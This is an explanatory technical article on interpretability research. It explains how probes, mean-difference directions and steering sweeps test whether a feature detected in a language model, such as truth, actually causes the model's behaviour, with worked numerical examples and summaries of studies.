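# Dose-response evidence that a detected feature causes a model's behaviour

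## Features, interventions and what it means to cause a behaviour

A language model computes its next word from long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers study those numbers to find out how the model arrives at its output. They often look for a pattern in the numbers that tracks some concept, such as whether a statement is true, and then change that pattern while the model runs to see whether the behaviour changes too. In a dose-response test, they make the change at several strengths, much as a pharmacologist gives several doses of a drug, and record how much the behaviour changes at each.

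Truth is one of the better-studied features. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of LLaMA-2-13B, an open language model from Meta, as it processed true and false statements. Classifiers trained only on comparisons of numbers sorted statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. This accuracy alone doesn't show that the model uses the truth signal when someone asks it whether a statement is true.

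Marks and Tegmark tested that by pushing the states along the direction each classifier had learned. They pushed far enough that the classifier rated the average false statement the same as the average true one. They scored the effect from 0, where the model's answers did not move, to 1, where the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The direction from logistic regression, a standard training method, scored 0.07, while a direction computed from the same data as a plain difference of averages scored 0.26. With training statements about cities, the scores were 0.13 and 0.77, although the two kinds of classifier sorted the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracies alone would not have revealed the difference.

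### What a feature is

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. Each layer adds its output to the list. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, or the hidden state. It may hold 4,096 numbers in a model with 7 billion parameters, but three are enough for an example. Suppose a token enters with (1, 0, 4), one layer adds (0.5, 1, 0) and the next adds (0.5, 0, 1). The hidden state is then (2, 1, 5).

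A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents. Here it will usually be represented as a direction, which is a list with as many entries as the hidden state, scaled to length 1. For example, if the direction is $d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the state is $(2, 1, 5)$, multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.0. This number is the projection of the state onto the direction, and from here on we call it the feature's value. The state's third entry doesn't affect it because the third entry of $d$ is 0.

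A linear probe is a classifier that weighs the entries of the hidden state, adds them up and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

With weights $w = (1.2, 1.6, 0)$ and an offset $b = -3.2$, the state above gets a score of 0.8, which the sigmoid function converts to a 69% probability of "true". Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels. The language model only supplies the states, so the probe's accuracy does not depend on what later layers do with them.

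The mean difference is simpler to compute. It is the average hidden state of the true statements minus the average hidden state of the false ones. If the averages are (2.2, 1.6, 4) and (1, 0, 4), the difference is (1.2, 1.6, 0), which has length 2 and points along $d$. The probe and the mean difference agree in this toy example because the numbers were chosen that way, but in real networks they often disagree. Marks and Tegmark explain that logistic regression tilts its weights away from other features that overlap with truth. This can help the probe separate true statements from false ones, but the resulting direction is no longer the one along which truth varies.

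Both methods need labelled examples, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It might rebuild (2, 1, 5) as 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 5.0 × (0, 0, 1), which comes to (1.2, 1.6, 5) and leaves an error of (0.8, −0.6, 0). Each dictionary direction is an SAE feature. Someone then reads the texts on which a feature is active and writes a label for it, such as "factual claims". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats these labels as hypotheses that still need testing on texts the labeller has not seen.

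### Four ways to intervene

An intervention changes the hidden state $h$ into $h'$ partway through the computation, and the remaining layers run as usual. The last column shows what happens to the state (2, 1, 5), whose feature value is 2.0.

| Intervention | What the tester does | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adds a chosen amount $\alpha$ of the direction to the state | $h' = h + \alpha d$ | $\alpha = 1$ gives (2.6, 1.8, 5), value 3.0 |
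| Ablation | Removes the feature's value, or swaps in an uninformative one such as its average | $h' = h - (d \cdot h)\,d$ | (0.8, −0.6, 5), value 0 |
| Scaling | Multiplies the value the feature already has by a factor $s$ | $h' = h + (s - 1)(d \cdot h)\,d$ | $s = 1.5$ gives (2.6, 1.8, 5), value 3.0 |
| Patching | Replaces the value with the one the feature takes on another input | $h' = h + (d \cdot h_{\text{other}} - d \cdot h)\,d$ | a value of 0.6 from another input gives (1.16, −0.12, 5) |

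Steering and scaling happen to produce the same state in this example, but they can differ on other inputs. Steering adds the same amount whatever the feature's value is, while scaling multiplies the value the model computed. On an input where the value is 0.4, steering by 1 raises it to 1.4, but scaling by 1.5 raises it only to 0.6. Where the value is 0, scaling has no effect.

A cruder form of patching, whole-state patching, copies the entire hidden state at one location without isolating a direction. Marks and Tegmark used it to decide where in the model to look for a representation of truth. They ran the model on a false statement that put Chicago in Canada, and copied in states from the same sentence about Toronto, one token and layer at a time. The states at the end of the statement affected the answer, so they trained their classifiers on those states.

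"Dose" and "response" are used here as they are for a painkiller, where the dose is the number of milligrams in the tablet and the response is how much the pain falls compared with taking nothing. In steering, the dose is the size of the push and the response is the change in the tested behaviour compared with the unchanged model. If the model answers "yes" 20% of the time without steering and 35% of the time with it, the response is 15 percentage points.

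The state (2, 1, 5) has a length of about 5.5, so a push of 1 is about 18% of its length, but the same push is only 1% of the length of a state of length 100. Testers therefore usually state steering doses as a fraction of the residual stream's typical length. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that models adopt, instead measures the push in multiples of the highest activation that an SAE feature reached in a body of text. A "strength of 2" may therefore mean quite different pushes in different papers.

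KL divergence also comes up throughout, because an intervention can disturb far more than the behaviour under test. It measures how much the model's next-token probabilities have changed overall. For every possible token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the old probability to the new one, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the old probabilities. The result is zero when nothing has changed. If a model gave "True" 90% and "False" 10%, and an intervention shifts this to 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.12 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured an average of 0.11 nats after removing a group of SAE features from Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The removal also flipped some of the model's True/False answers. KL divergence measures only the size of the change, so the same figure could come from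 a shift in the answer under test or in something irrelevant.

### Four claims that papers run together

"The model has a truth feature" can mean at least four things:

1. A probe can read the concept from the hidden state.
2. Pushing the state along the direction changes the behaviour.
3. The model's own variation in the feature changes the behaviour in normal running.
4. The feature carries most of the effect.

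A feature can be decodable without giving control over the model's behaviour, and the reverse also happens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared decoding and steering across 72 combinations of model and task. It decoded answers by applying the model's own output layer to intermediate layers, rather than by training a probe. In 3 cases the answer was decodable at intermediate layers but steering failed. In 10 cases steering worked although the answer was not decodable at any of those layers. Marks and Tegmark similarly found that the mean difference in activations between likely and unlikely text made a poor truth classifier, yet shifting activations along it scored 0.70 at making the model treat false statements as true. They say they cannot explain why.

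The third claim differs from the second in that the model, rather than a tester, sets the feature's value. In the toy example, the feature averages 0.6 on false statements and 2.6 on true ones. Adding 10 may well change the answer, but the model never produces such values itself, so the result doesn't show whether the ordinary difference between 0.6 and 2.6 matters. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, addresses this by calling a feature "steerable" only if setting it to a new value produces the response that the model would give to real inputs with that value. Marks and Tegmark's scoring comes close to this standard, because they derive both the shift they apply and the scale they use to measure its effect from the difference between real true and false statements.

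For the fourth claim, suppose a model answers TRUE to 90% of true statements and 10% of false ones, a gap of 80 points. A tester then holds the feature at 1.6 on every input, and the gap shrinks to 60 points. The model was using the feature, so the third claim stands, but the feature accounted for only a quarter of the gap. The other 60 points came from something else. This pattern is realistic for truth. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) trained a second truth probe perpendicular to the first, and it still did better than chance. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) moved the representation of a premise along such directions and concluded that they are some, but not all, of the causes of how the model judges a related sentence. Even circuits, whole sets of connected components, typically explain only 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour,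 according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

Each claim needs different evidence, and the wording of papers often leaves unclear which claim is meant. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and compared what each sentence asserted with what the method could establish. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. Verbs such as "encodes" cause much of this ambiguity, because some readers take them to mean the first claim and others the third. Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not think the findings are unreliable.

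### Necessity, sufficiency and the backup generator

Suppose a hospital runs on mains electricity and has a backup generator. To find out what powers the lights, an inspector cuts the mains. The generator starts and the lights stay on. This shows that the mains is not necessary for the lights, but not that it played no part, since it was powering them until it was cut. The mains is sufficient, because it keeps the lights on when the generator is disconnected. The generator is also sufficient, so the lights go out only when both are cut.

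Networks have backups of this kind, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that they can make a feature dispensable under ablation even though the model uses it. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence against a feature. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) trained a truth probe with 77% accuracy on an Italian model, Minerva-7B, and removed the probe's direction while the model answered questions containing a false premise. The removal restored none of the correct answers that the premise had suppressed, and they conclude that the direction has no causal role in what the model writes. They may be right, but a second route to the same answer would produce the same null result, and it is not obvious that removing a truth signal should make answers truer.

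Barez and colleagues turn both ideas into scores. Let $M$ be some measure of the behaviour, for instance the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong answer:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{part removed}}}{M_{\text{normal}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only this part active}}}{M_{\text{normal}}}$$

Suppose the gap is normally 4.0, falls to 3.6 without the part, and is 3.0 when everything except the part is replaced by uninformative values. Necessity is then 0.10 and sufficiency is 0.75. As in the hospital example, the part can produce most of the effect on its own, but something else compensates when it is removed.

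"Sufficient" is also used more loosely, which causes confusion. Researchers may call a feature sufficient because steering it changed the output while the rest of the network ran normally. Barez and colleagues' score is much stricter because it requires the behaviour to survive when the rest of the network contributes nothing.

### What an intervention settles

A medical trial needs many patients because nobody can both take a tablet and not take it. But a tester can run a network twice on the same prompt, with any random choices held fixed, and make one edit in the second run. If the output differs, the edit caused the difference, because nothing else changed. Even a strong correlation cannot show this. The conclusion is certain only for that edit on that prompt, and Joshi and colleagues caution that extending it to other inputs takes further assumptions.

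The causal claim also applies to the numbers added to the state, whatever the direction is called. Pushing along $d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ changes two entries of the state at once. If one of them also tracks how confident a sentence sounds, the push changed confidence along with truth, and either could have changed the answer. Measuring the output better would not separate the two effects. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge a version of this problem in their own work. Because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements, they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

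A successful edit does not show that the model normally produces the behaviour through the edited feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small numerical example, based on earlier work by Makelov and others. Input A produces the state (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0). Later layers ignore the first entry and output the sum of the second and third, so A gives 1 and B gives 0. The difference in output normally comes entirely from the third entry. A patch then copies A's value into B along a direction that mixes the first two entries equally. B's state becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, matching A's, although its third entry has not changed. The patch used information from the first entry, which later layers ignore, to change the second, which is normally 0 for both inputs.

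## Why a detectable feature need not be one the model uses

Training a probe doesn't take later layers into account, so it can produce a direction that those layers barely respond to. This is common because the direction that best separates two classes is usually not the direction in which their averages differ.

### Why the best probe tilts away from the mean difference

Take the hidden states of many true and many false statements. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the mean difference. Let the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ record how much each entry varies within a class and how closely each pair of entries varies together, and assume that it is the same for both classes. A probe with weights $w$ gives a state the score $w \cdot h$. The average scores of the two classes then differ by $w \cdot \Delta\mu$, while the scores within each class have variance $w^\top \Sigma w$. The classes are easiest to tell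 apart when the difference is large compared with the variation, so the best probe maximises

$$\frac{(w \cdot \Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

Doubling $w$ leaves this ratio unchanged, so it is enough to hold $w \cdot \Delta\mu$ at 1 and look for the weights with the smallest variance. At that minimum the gradient of the variance, $2\Sigma w$, must be parallel to the gradient of the constraint, which is $\Delta\mu$. Hence

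$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

Statisticians call this the Fisher discriminant. It points along the mean difference only in special cases, such as when all entries vary equally and independently.

Suppose the state has just two entries. The average true state is (1, 0) and the average false state is (0, 0), so the mean difference is (1, 0). Each entry has variance 1 within each class, and the two entries have a correlation of 0.9. Then

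$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w \propto (1, -0.9)$$

The second entry has the same average in both classes, yet the probe gives it almost as much weight as the first because it helps estimate the noise in the first. In the state (1.5, 1.6), for example, the first entry is closer to 1 than to 0, which suggests a true statement. But the second entry is all noise, and on average 0.9 times that noise, or 1.44, is also in the first entry. Subtracting 1.44 from 1.5 leaves 0.06, so the statement is probably false.

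The table compares the two directions. AUROC, a standard score for classifiers, is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. Both directions have length 1 for the pushes.

| | Mean difference (1, 0) | Probe (1, −0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the classes, in standard deviations of the score | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Effect of a push of 1, if the output is the first entry | +1.00 | +0.74 |
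| Effect of a push of 1, if the output is the first entry plus twice the second | +1.00 | −0.59 |

The probe is much better than the mean difference at detecting truth but worse at changing the output. In the last row, pushing along the probe's direction moves the output the wrong way because it lowers the second entry. It also takes the state out of its usual range sooner. The two entries normally rise and fall together, but the probe's direction raises one and lowers the other, so a push of 1 covers 3.1 standard deviations of the normal variation along that direction, compared with one along the mean difference.

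Neuroscientists met the same problem when decoding brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that a decoder can put substantial weight on a channel whose activity is independent of the brain process under study. They recover the pattern that the process produces by multiplying the decoder's weights by the covariance of the data. In the example above, this turns (1, −0.9) into a multiple of (1, 0).

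The mean difference isn't guaranteed to be the best steering direction either, because it too comes only from the states. The best steering direction depends on the later layers. Let $g$ hold the change in the target behaviour per unit change in each entry of the state. For small pushes of size $\alpha$ along $v$, the KL divergence of the model's next-token probabilities is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top G v$, where the matrix $G$ measures how sensitive the output is to each direction. The direction with the most effect on the target for a given overall disturbance is then

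$$v \propto G^{-1} g$$

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) uses this formula, with an extra term that stabilises the inverse. The formula has the same form as the Fisher discriminant, but the discriminant's $\Sigma$ and $\Delta\mu$ describe the states that reach a layer, while $G$ and $g$ describe what the rest of the network does with them. The two directions could coincide, but training a probe does not ensure that they do.

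### From control tasks to AxBench

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, in which a probe has to learn arbitrary labels, such as a random category for each word. A probe that succeeds at this can learn labels that the network never represented, so its accuracy on a real concept is weak evidence that the network represents that concept. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and measures how much the model's predictions change. According to Shafran and Geva, Elazar and colleagues' results showed that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information matters to the model's behaviour.

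The direction that reads a concept may not control it when used for steering. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, named this mismatch the "predict/control discrepancy" and suggested a cause besides noise. In their hypothetical example, a layer adds information about the previous word to the state of the current one, storing the previous word's features along rotated directions to keep the two words apart. The state then holds two toxicity directions, one for each word. A probe trained on the last token of a prompt, which may be a harmless function word, could learn only the previous word's direction. Subtracting that direction might do little if the next word depends mainly on the current word's toxicity. They call this analysis speculative.

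*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the discrepancy on a larger scale. It tested a dozen methods of detecting concepts or steering towards them, using 500 concepts at each of four sites, two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models. Probes and mean differences detected the concepts about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.942. For steering, another language model rated whether the text contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, giving an overall score from 0 to 2. Mean differences scored 0.239 and probes 0.098, both far below the 0.894 that the same models reached when a prompt asked for the concept.

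AxBench also showed that choosing features by how well they detect a concept can fail to improve steering. When Wu and colleagues picked the SAE feature that best classified their training examples, instead of choosing one by its existing label, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, also found that probes were weak at steering. For simple concepts, they got better results from directions based on the model's output vocabulary. They attribute the probes' weakness partly to spurious correlations that probes learn.

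### Between the probe and the mean difference

These studies compared a few fixed directions, so they could show which one steered better but not where between them each task works best. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous family of directions instead:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A larger $\lambda$ weakens the correction for noise. In the two-entry example, $\lambda = 0$ gives the probe (1, −0.9), $\lambda = 1$ gives (1, −0.45) and $\lambda = 10$ gives (1, −0.08), which is almost the mean difference. They state $\lambda$ in multiples of $\tau$, the average variance per entry within a class, so that models with very different scales are comparable.

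The experiments used three models, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and two main concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. The truthfulness test measured how far steering raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The sentiment test used 2,000 Yelp reviews and measured the odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was". Both tests compared all directions at the same small side effect, a fixed KL divergence on 200 unrelated sentences, so that no direction could score higher just by disturbing the model more.

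The table gives their results at one layer per model, a little before the middle. Where it shows a range, they could not tell the directions in that range apart from the best one. The last column compares the steering effect of the direction at $\lambda = \tau$, which is close to the best probe, with that of the mean difference.

| Concept and model | Best for probing | AUROC there | Best for steering | Effect at $\tau$ relative to mean difference |
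|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | $\tau$ to $3\tau$ | 0.960 | $316\tau$ | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | $\tau$ | 0.961 | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | $0.3\tau$ to $\tau$ | 0.968 | $32\tau$ | 0.64 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | $3\tau$ | 0.981 | $32\tau$ | 0.76 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | $3\tau$ | 0.966 | $32\tau$ | 0.79 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | $\tau$ | 0.978 | $10\tau$ to $32\tau$ | 1.00 |

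In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. The mean difference was a mediocre probe, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, most of the gap follows from geometry. Directions at the probe end of the family have a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and holding the side effect fixed allows a push along them only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as along the mean difference. If only the part of the push along the mean difference matters, the truthfulness effect at $\tau$ should be 0.33 to 0.38 times that of the mean difference, depending on the model. The measured values were somewhat lower than predicted for LLaMA and Qwen, and almost twice the prediction for Gemma.

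The results for sentiment are less clear. Directions between the probe and the mean difference steered 27–56% better than the mean difference itself, but the probe used whole reviews, while steering used short excerpts. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the advantage vanished in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The best directions for probing and steering still lay in different parts of the family in all six cases. This separation is therefore fairly robust, but the best direction for steering depends on details such as the choice of texts.

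They then repeated the comparison at ten depths in three models for two concepts, and the split appeared in 59 of the 60 combinations. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where probing and steering both peaked at $\tau$ and the mean difference did not move the answers towards the truth at all. The 59 are not all strong evidence, because neighbouring layers of one model are hardly independent, and at some layers, such as layer 6 of Gemma for truthfulness, almost no direction steered the answers. The split also held when they rotated the state towards the direction instead of adding to it, in the four cases where rotation could reach the same side effect.

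Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's above-chance performance. The transferred mean difference kept 44–93% of the target's steering effect. In 11 of 12 pairings, it kept a smaller share than the probe did. Sadeghi and Becker treat this difference only as a tendency, because the pairings share the same three models and the maps fit the concept texts less well than neutral text.

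They state several other limits. The family consists of single directions computed by formula, so the results may not carry over to SAE features or probes trained in other ways. The family's probe end is not the exact Fisher discriminant, because they had fewer examples than the state has entries, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. The truthfulness directions come from the same dataset as the test questions. They measured the side effect only on the next token of neutral sentences, so two directions with equal scores might disrupt the task itself to different degrees. A larger margin for the true answer also does not always change which answer the model gives.

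Switching to the mean difference doesn't guarantee control either. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe that predicted whether a model's answer would be correct, and tested seven ways of turning this signal into a steering direction, including the probe's weights, the mean difference and three trained adapters. All the steering mechanisms functioned and the outputs changed, but not in the intended direction. The evaluations were small.

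### What the later layers respond to

A probe direction may also steer poorly because it lies mostly along directions to which the rest of the network is insensitive. Shafran and Geva tested this on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The output's sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Mean-difference directions were 26% more influential than probe directions, which were 38% more influential than random ones.

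When probes were trained to use only the 128 most influential directions for each concept, median steering scores rose by 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, with Mistral and Qwen in between. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. An ordinary probe therefore uses many directions that help slightly with detection but hardly affect the output.

The sensitive directions also change from one text to the next. In most of the models, the best directions for promoting the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A fixed direction that promotes a concept in one prompt can suppress it in another. The effect of steering also depends on the token where it is applied. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", steering towards green at the word "green" had an estimated effect on the answer 3.2 times as large as steering at the final word,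 seven tokens later.

### Readable tokens without influence, and the reverse

The role of location is easiest to see in a small model with one simple task. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count the black shapes on a grid, which held between one and ten. The model reached 100% accuracy. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each as a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches and supplies the final answer. At each of the 12 layers, Huang and Chang trained probes to read the total count from single tokens. They also copied whole tokens between images with different counts to see whether the answer changed.

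| Token | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of copying the token |
|---|---|---|
| Object patch, middle layers | Low but rising | Changes the answer |
| Object patch, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS token, middle layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS token, final layers | Above 90% | Changes the answer |

Huang and Chang copied a square's middle-layer state from a two-object image onto the same square in a one-object image. The square was in both images, so the copy added no object, but surprisingly the model now answered "two". In later layers, probes could read the count almost perfectly from the same patches, yet copying them had no effect. One reason is that the answer comes from the CLS token, so nothing in an object patch can reach the output once the last attention layer has moved information between tokens. A probe can therefore be accurate on a patch that can no longer affect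 the answer.

Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing the count into the CLS token in the middle layers, so later layers correct a copied value. They call this explanation preliminary.

The evidence that probes read some influential tokens poorly is weaker, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and copying a whole token moves everything in it, not only the count. The copied signal was also imprecise. Copying one object's state from a three-object image into a one-object image raised the answer to two but never to three. The study covers 20 image pairs and one small model, but it shows that testing only where probes are accurate can miss locations that influence the model's answer.

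### Readable from the start of training

As a model trains, a feature might also become readable before it influences the model's output. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) looked for such a delay in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. The study covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000, on four kinds of task. In each case, Xun trained a probe for the target variable, checked how well the model's own output separated the right answers, and steered along the probe's direction.

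The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at the first checkpoint, in every size. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.52, near chance, to 0.91, passing 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, steering had an effect indistinguishable from that of random directions. Four combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps, showed a significant effect in the wrong direction. Only the largest model at step 8,000 showed a significant effect in the right direction, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. About two of 48 results would cross the study's threshold by chance.

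In these measurements, the readable representations mostly never became causal, although the subtitle, *Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal*, implies that they eventually do. Xun reports that readability came first in 11 of 11 cases, but the analysis had selected those cases for having that order. Also, when a probe is nearly perfect while the model still answers at chance, the probe may only be detecting information from the prompt that the network carries along without using.

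The steering result is also hard to interpret because Xun steered only along the probe's own direction at a single site, and steering along the mean difference might have worked better. The effects stayed flat at every strength tested, but in the two largest models the measurement noise exceeded the largest effect seen anywhere in the study, so small real effects would have gone unnoticed. The results support the narrow conclusion that a nearly perfect probe can supply a useless steering direction at almost any stage of training, but they don't establish when, or whether, the models begin to use the variable.

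### What a probe is still good for

A probe can be useful for monitoring a model even if later layers don't use the direction it reads, just as a barometer is useful for forecasting rain even though turning its needle doesn't bring rain. The probe's score only has to track falsehood to warn that a model is probably answering falsely. Xun draws the same distinction and finds that the data support using probes to monitor models but not to control them.

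The monitor's accuracy depends on correlations in the data. In the two-entry example, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 because the noise in the two entries was correlated. If that correlation disappears on a new kind of text, subtracting the second entry adds noise instead of removing it, and the probe's AUROC falls to 0.70, while the mean difference's AUROC stays at 0.76. High accuracy on held-out examples from the same dataset doesn't rule out this weakness, so a monitor needs testing on the kinds of text it will be used on.

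A probe can also be used to choose when to steer, while the steering itself uses a different direction. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "I don't know" on questions about obscure facts. This turned many uncertain wrong answers into admissions of ignorance, but some correct answers were lost too. They then steered only on questions that a probe had flagged as likely to be answered wrongly. For the same loss of correct answers, this raised the share of uncertain wrong answers that became admissions of ignorance from 25% to 29% for LLaMA, from 12% to 25% for Qwen, and from 15% to 17% for Gemma. A simpler signal, the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer, worked about as well overall.

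A probe narrows the search for causes. A model may have dozens of layers with thousands of dimensions each, and the directions that probes find are at least more influential than random ones. But probe accuracy is a poor predictor of which candidate will steer best, and the counting model shows that the most readable location can be the wrong one. Computing the mean difference from the probe's training examples takes almost no extra compute, so a tester can try steering with both directions at several layers, including some where the probe was less accurate.

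## Running a steering sweep and fitting the dose-response curve

In 1965 the British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed nine aspects of an association that help in judging whether it is causal. One was a gradient, such as the rise in lung cancer death rates with the number of cigarettes people smoke each day. Hill thought this added a great deal to the finding that smokers die of the disease more often than non-smokers. An unknown trait that both drew people to smoking and gave them cancer could explain the gradient only if it were more common in heavy smokers than in light ones. Epidemiologists relied on such arguments because they could rarely assign people to smoke.

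Because the tester sets the dose, a single push that changes the output proves that the push caused the change. A sweep steers the same prompts at a series of doses to find where the effect occurs, since a single dose that does nothing may have been too small. Negative doses show whether lowering the feature does the opposite of raising it. If pushes in both directions make the behaviour more common, the tester may only be disrupting the model. A sweep also shows whether the behaviour changes at feature values the model reaches without steering or only at values far beyond them.

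### Choosing where to push

Before the sweep, the tester has to choose a layer and the tokens to steer. Probe accuracy is a poor guide to this choice, as the counting model showed. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives another example from a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and recorded the value of directions for emotion concepts, such as "blissful" and "hostile", while it read each activity. These values predicted the model's preferences about equally well at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only at the middle layers.

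Trying many layers and keeping the best one exaggerates the effect. Suppose steering does nothing at any of 20 layers. With 200 prompts per condition and a behaviour that occurs about half the time, the measured change at each layer has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 20 changes will average about 9 points, which will look like a modest effect. The remedy is to extract the direction from one set of examples, choose the layer and tokens on a second, and run the final sweep on a third.

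The dose also depends on how many tokens and layers the tester steers. A push at every token of a long answer can do much more than the same push at one token. Pushes at successive layers add up because the residual stream carries each one forward. If a tester adds 5% of the residual vector's length at each of ten layers, the total reaches about half the vector's length by the tenth, unless the layers in between cancel some of it. A dose reported as "0.05" is therefore incomplete without the layers and tokens steered.

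### Comparing the dose with the feature's natural range

To state the dose as a fraction of the residual stream's length, the tester first measures the average length $R$ at the chosen layer over ordinary text. A strength of $x$ then means

$$h' = h + xR\,d$$

where $d$ is the direction. This makes doses roughly comparable between layers and models, but it doesn't show whether a dose is large for the feature in question. For that, the tester records the feature's value on unsteered prompts, at the same layer and tokens, and divides the push by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of those values:

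$$\text{dose in natural standard deviations} = \frac{xR}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the residual length is 100 and the feature's natural value averages 4, with a standard deviation of 2. A strength of 0.05 adds 5, or 2.5 standard deviations, which raises the value on an average prompt from 4 to 9. A strength of 0.10 adds 10, or 5 standard deviations, which raises it to 14. If the natural values follow a bell curve, about one in 160 exceeds 9, and fewer than one in three million exceed 14. A push of 10% of the residual length can therefore take the feature far outside its natural range, because the feature normally accounts for a small part of the state.

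Standard deviations describe many features badly because the features' values don't follow a bell curve. An SAE feature, for example, is zero on most tokens and occasionally large. Percentiles work better for these features. The tester can report that a dose raises the feature to the 99th percentile of its natural values, or above the highest value in 10,000 prompts.

### Fitting the curve

The usual choice is a four-parameter logistic curve, an S-shape that gives the rate of the behaviour $P$ at each dose $x$:

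$$P(x) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + e^{-k(x - m)}}$$

$L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper plateaus, $k$ sets the steepness, and $m$ is the dose halfway between the plateaus. Pharmacologists usually replace $x$ with the logarithm of the dose. A negative dose has no logarithm, so a sweep with both signs must use the dose itself.

To continue the example, suppose the feature is truth and a tester steers false statements, counting how often the model answers TRUE. The best-fitting curve has plateaus at 4% and 84%, a steepness of 60 and a midpoint of 0.030. It gives these rates:

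| Strength | Average feature value | Natural standard deviations from the mean | TRUE answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −6 | −5 | 4% |
| −0.05 | −1 | −2.5 | 5% |
| −0.02 | 2 | −1 | 8% |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 15% |
| +0.02 | 6 | +1 | 32% |
| +0.03 | 7 | +1.5 | 44% |
| +0.05 | 9 | +2.5 | 65% |
| +0.07 | 11 | +3.5 | 77% |
| +0.10 | 14 | +5 | 83% |

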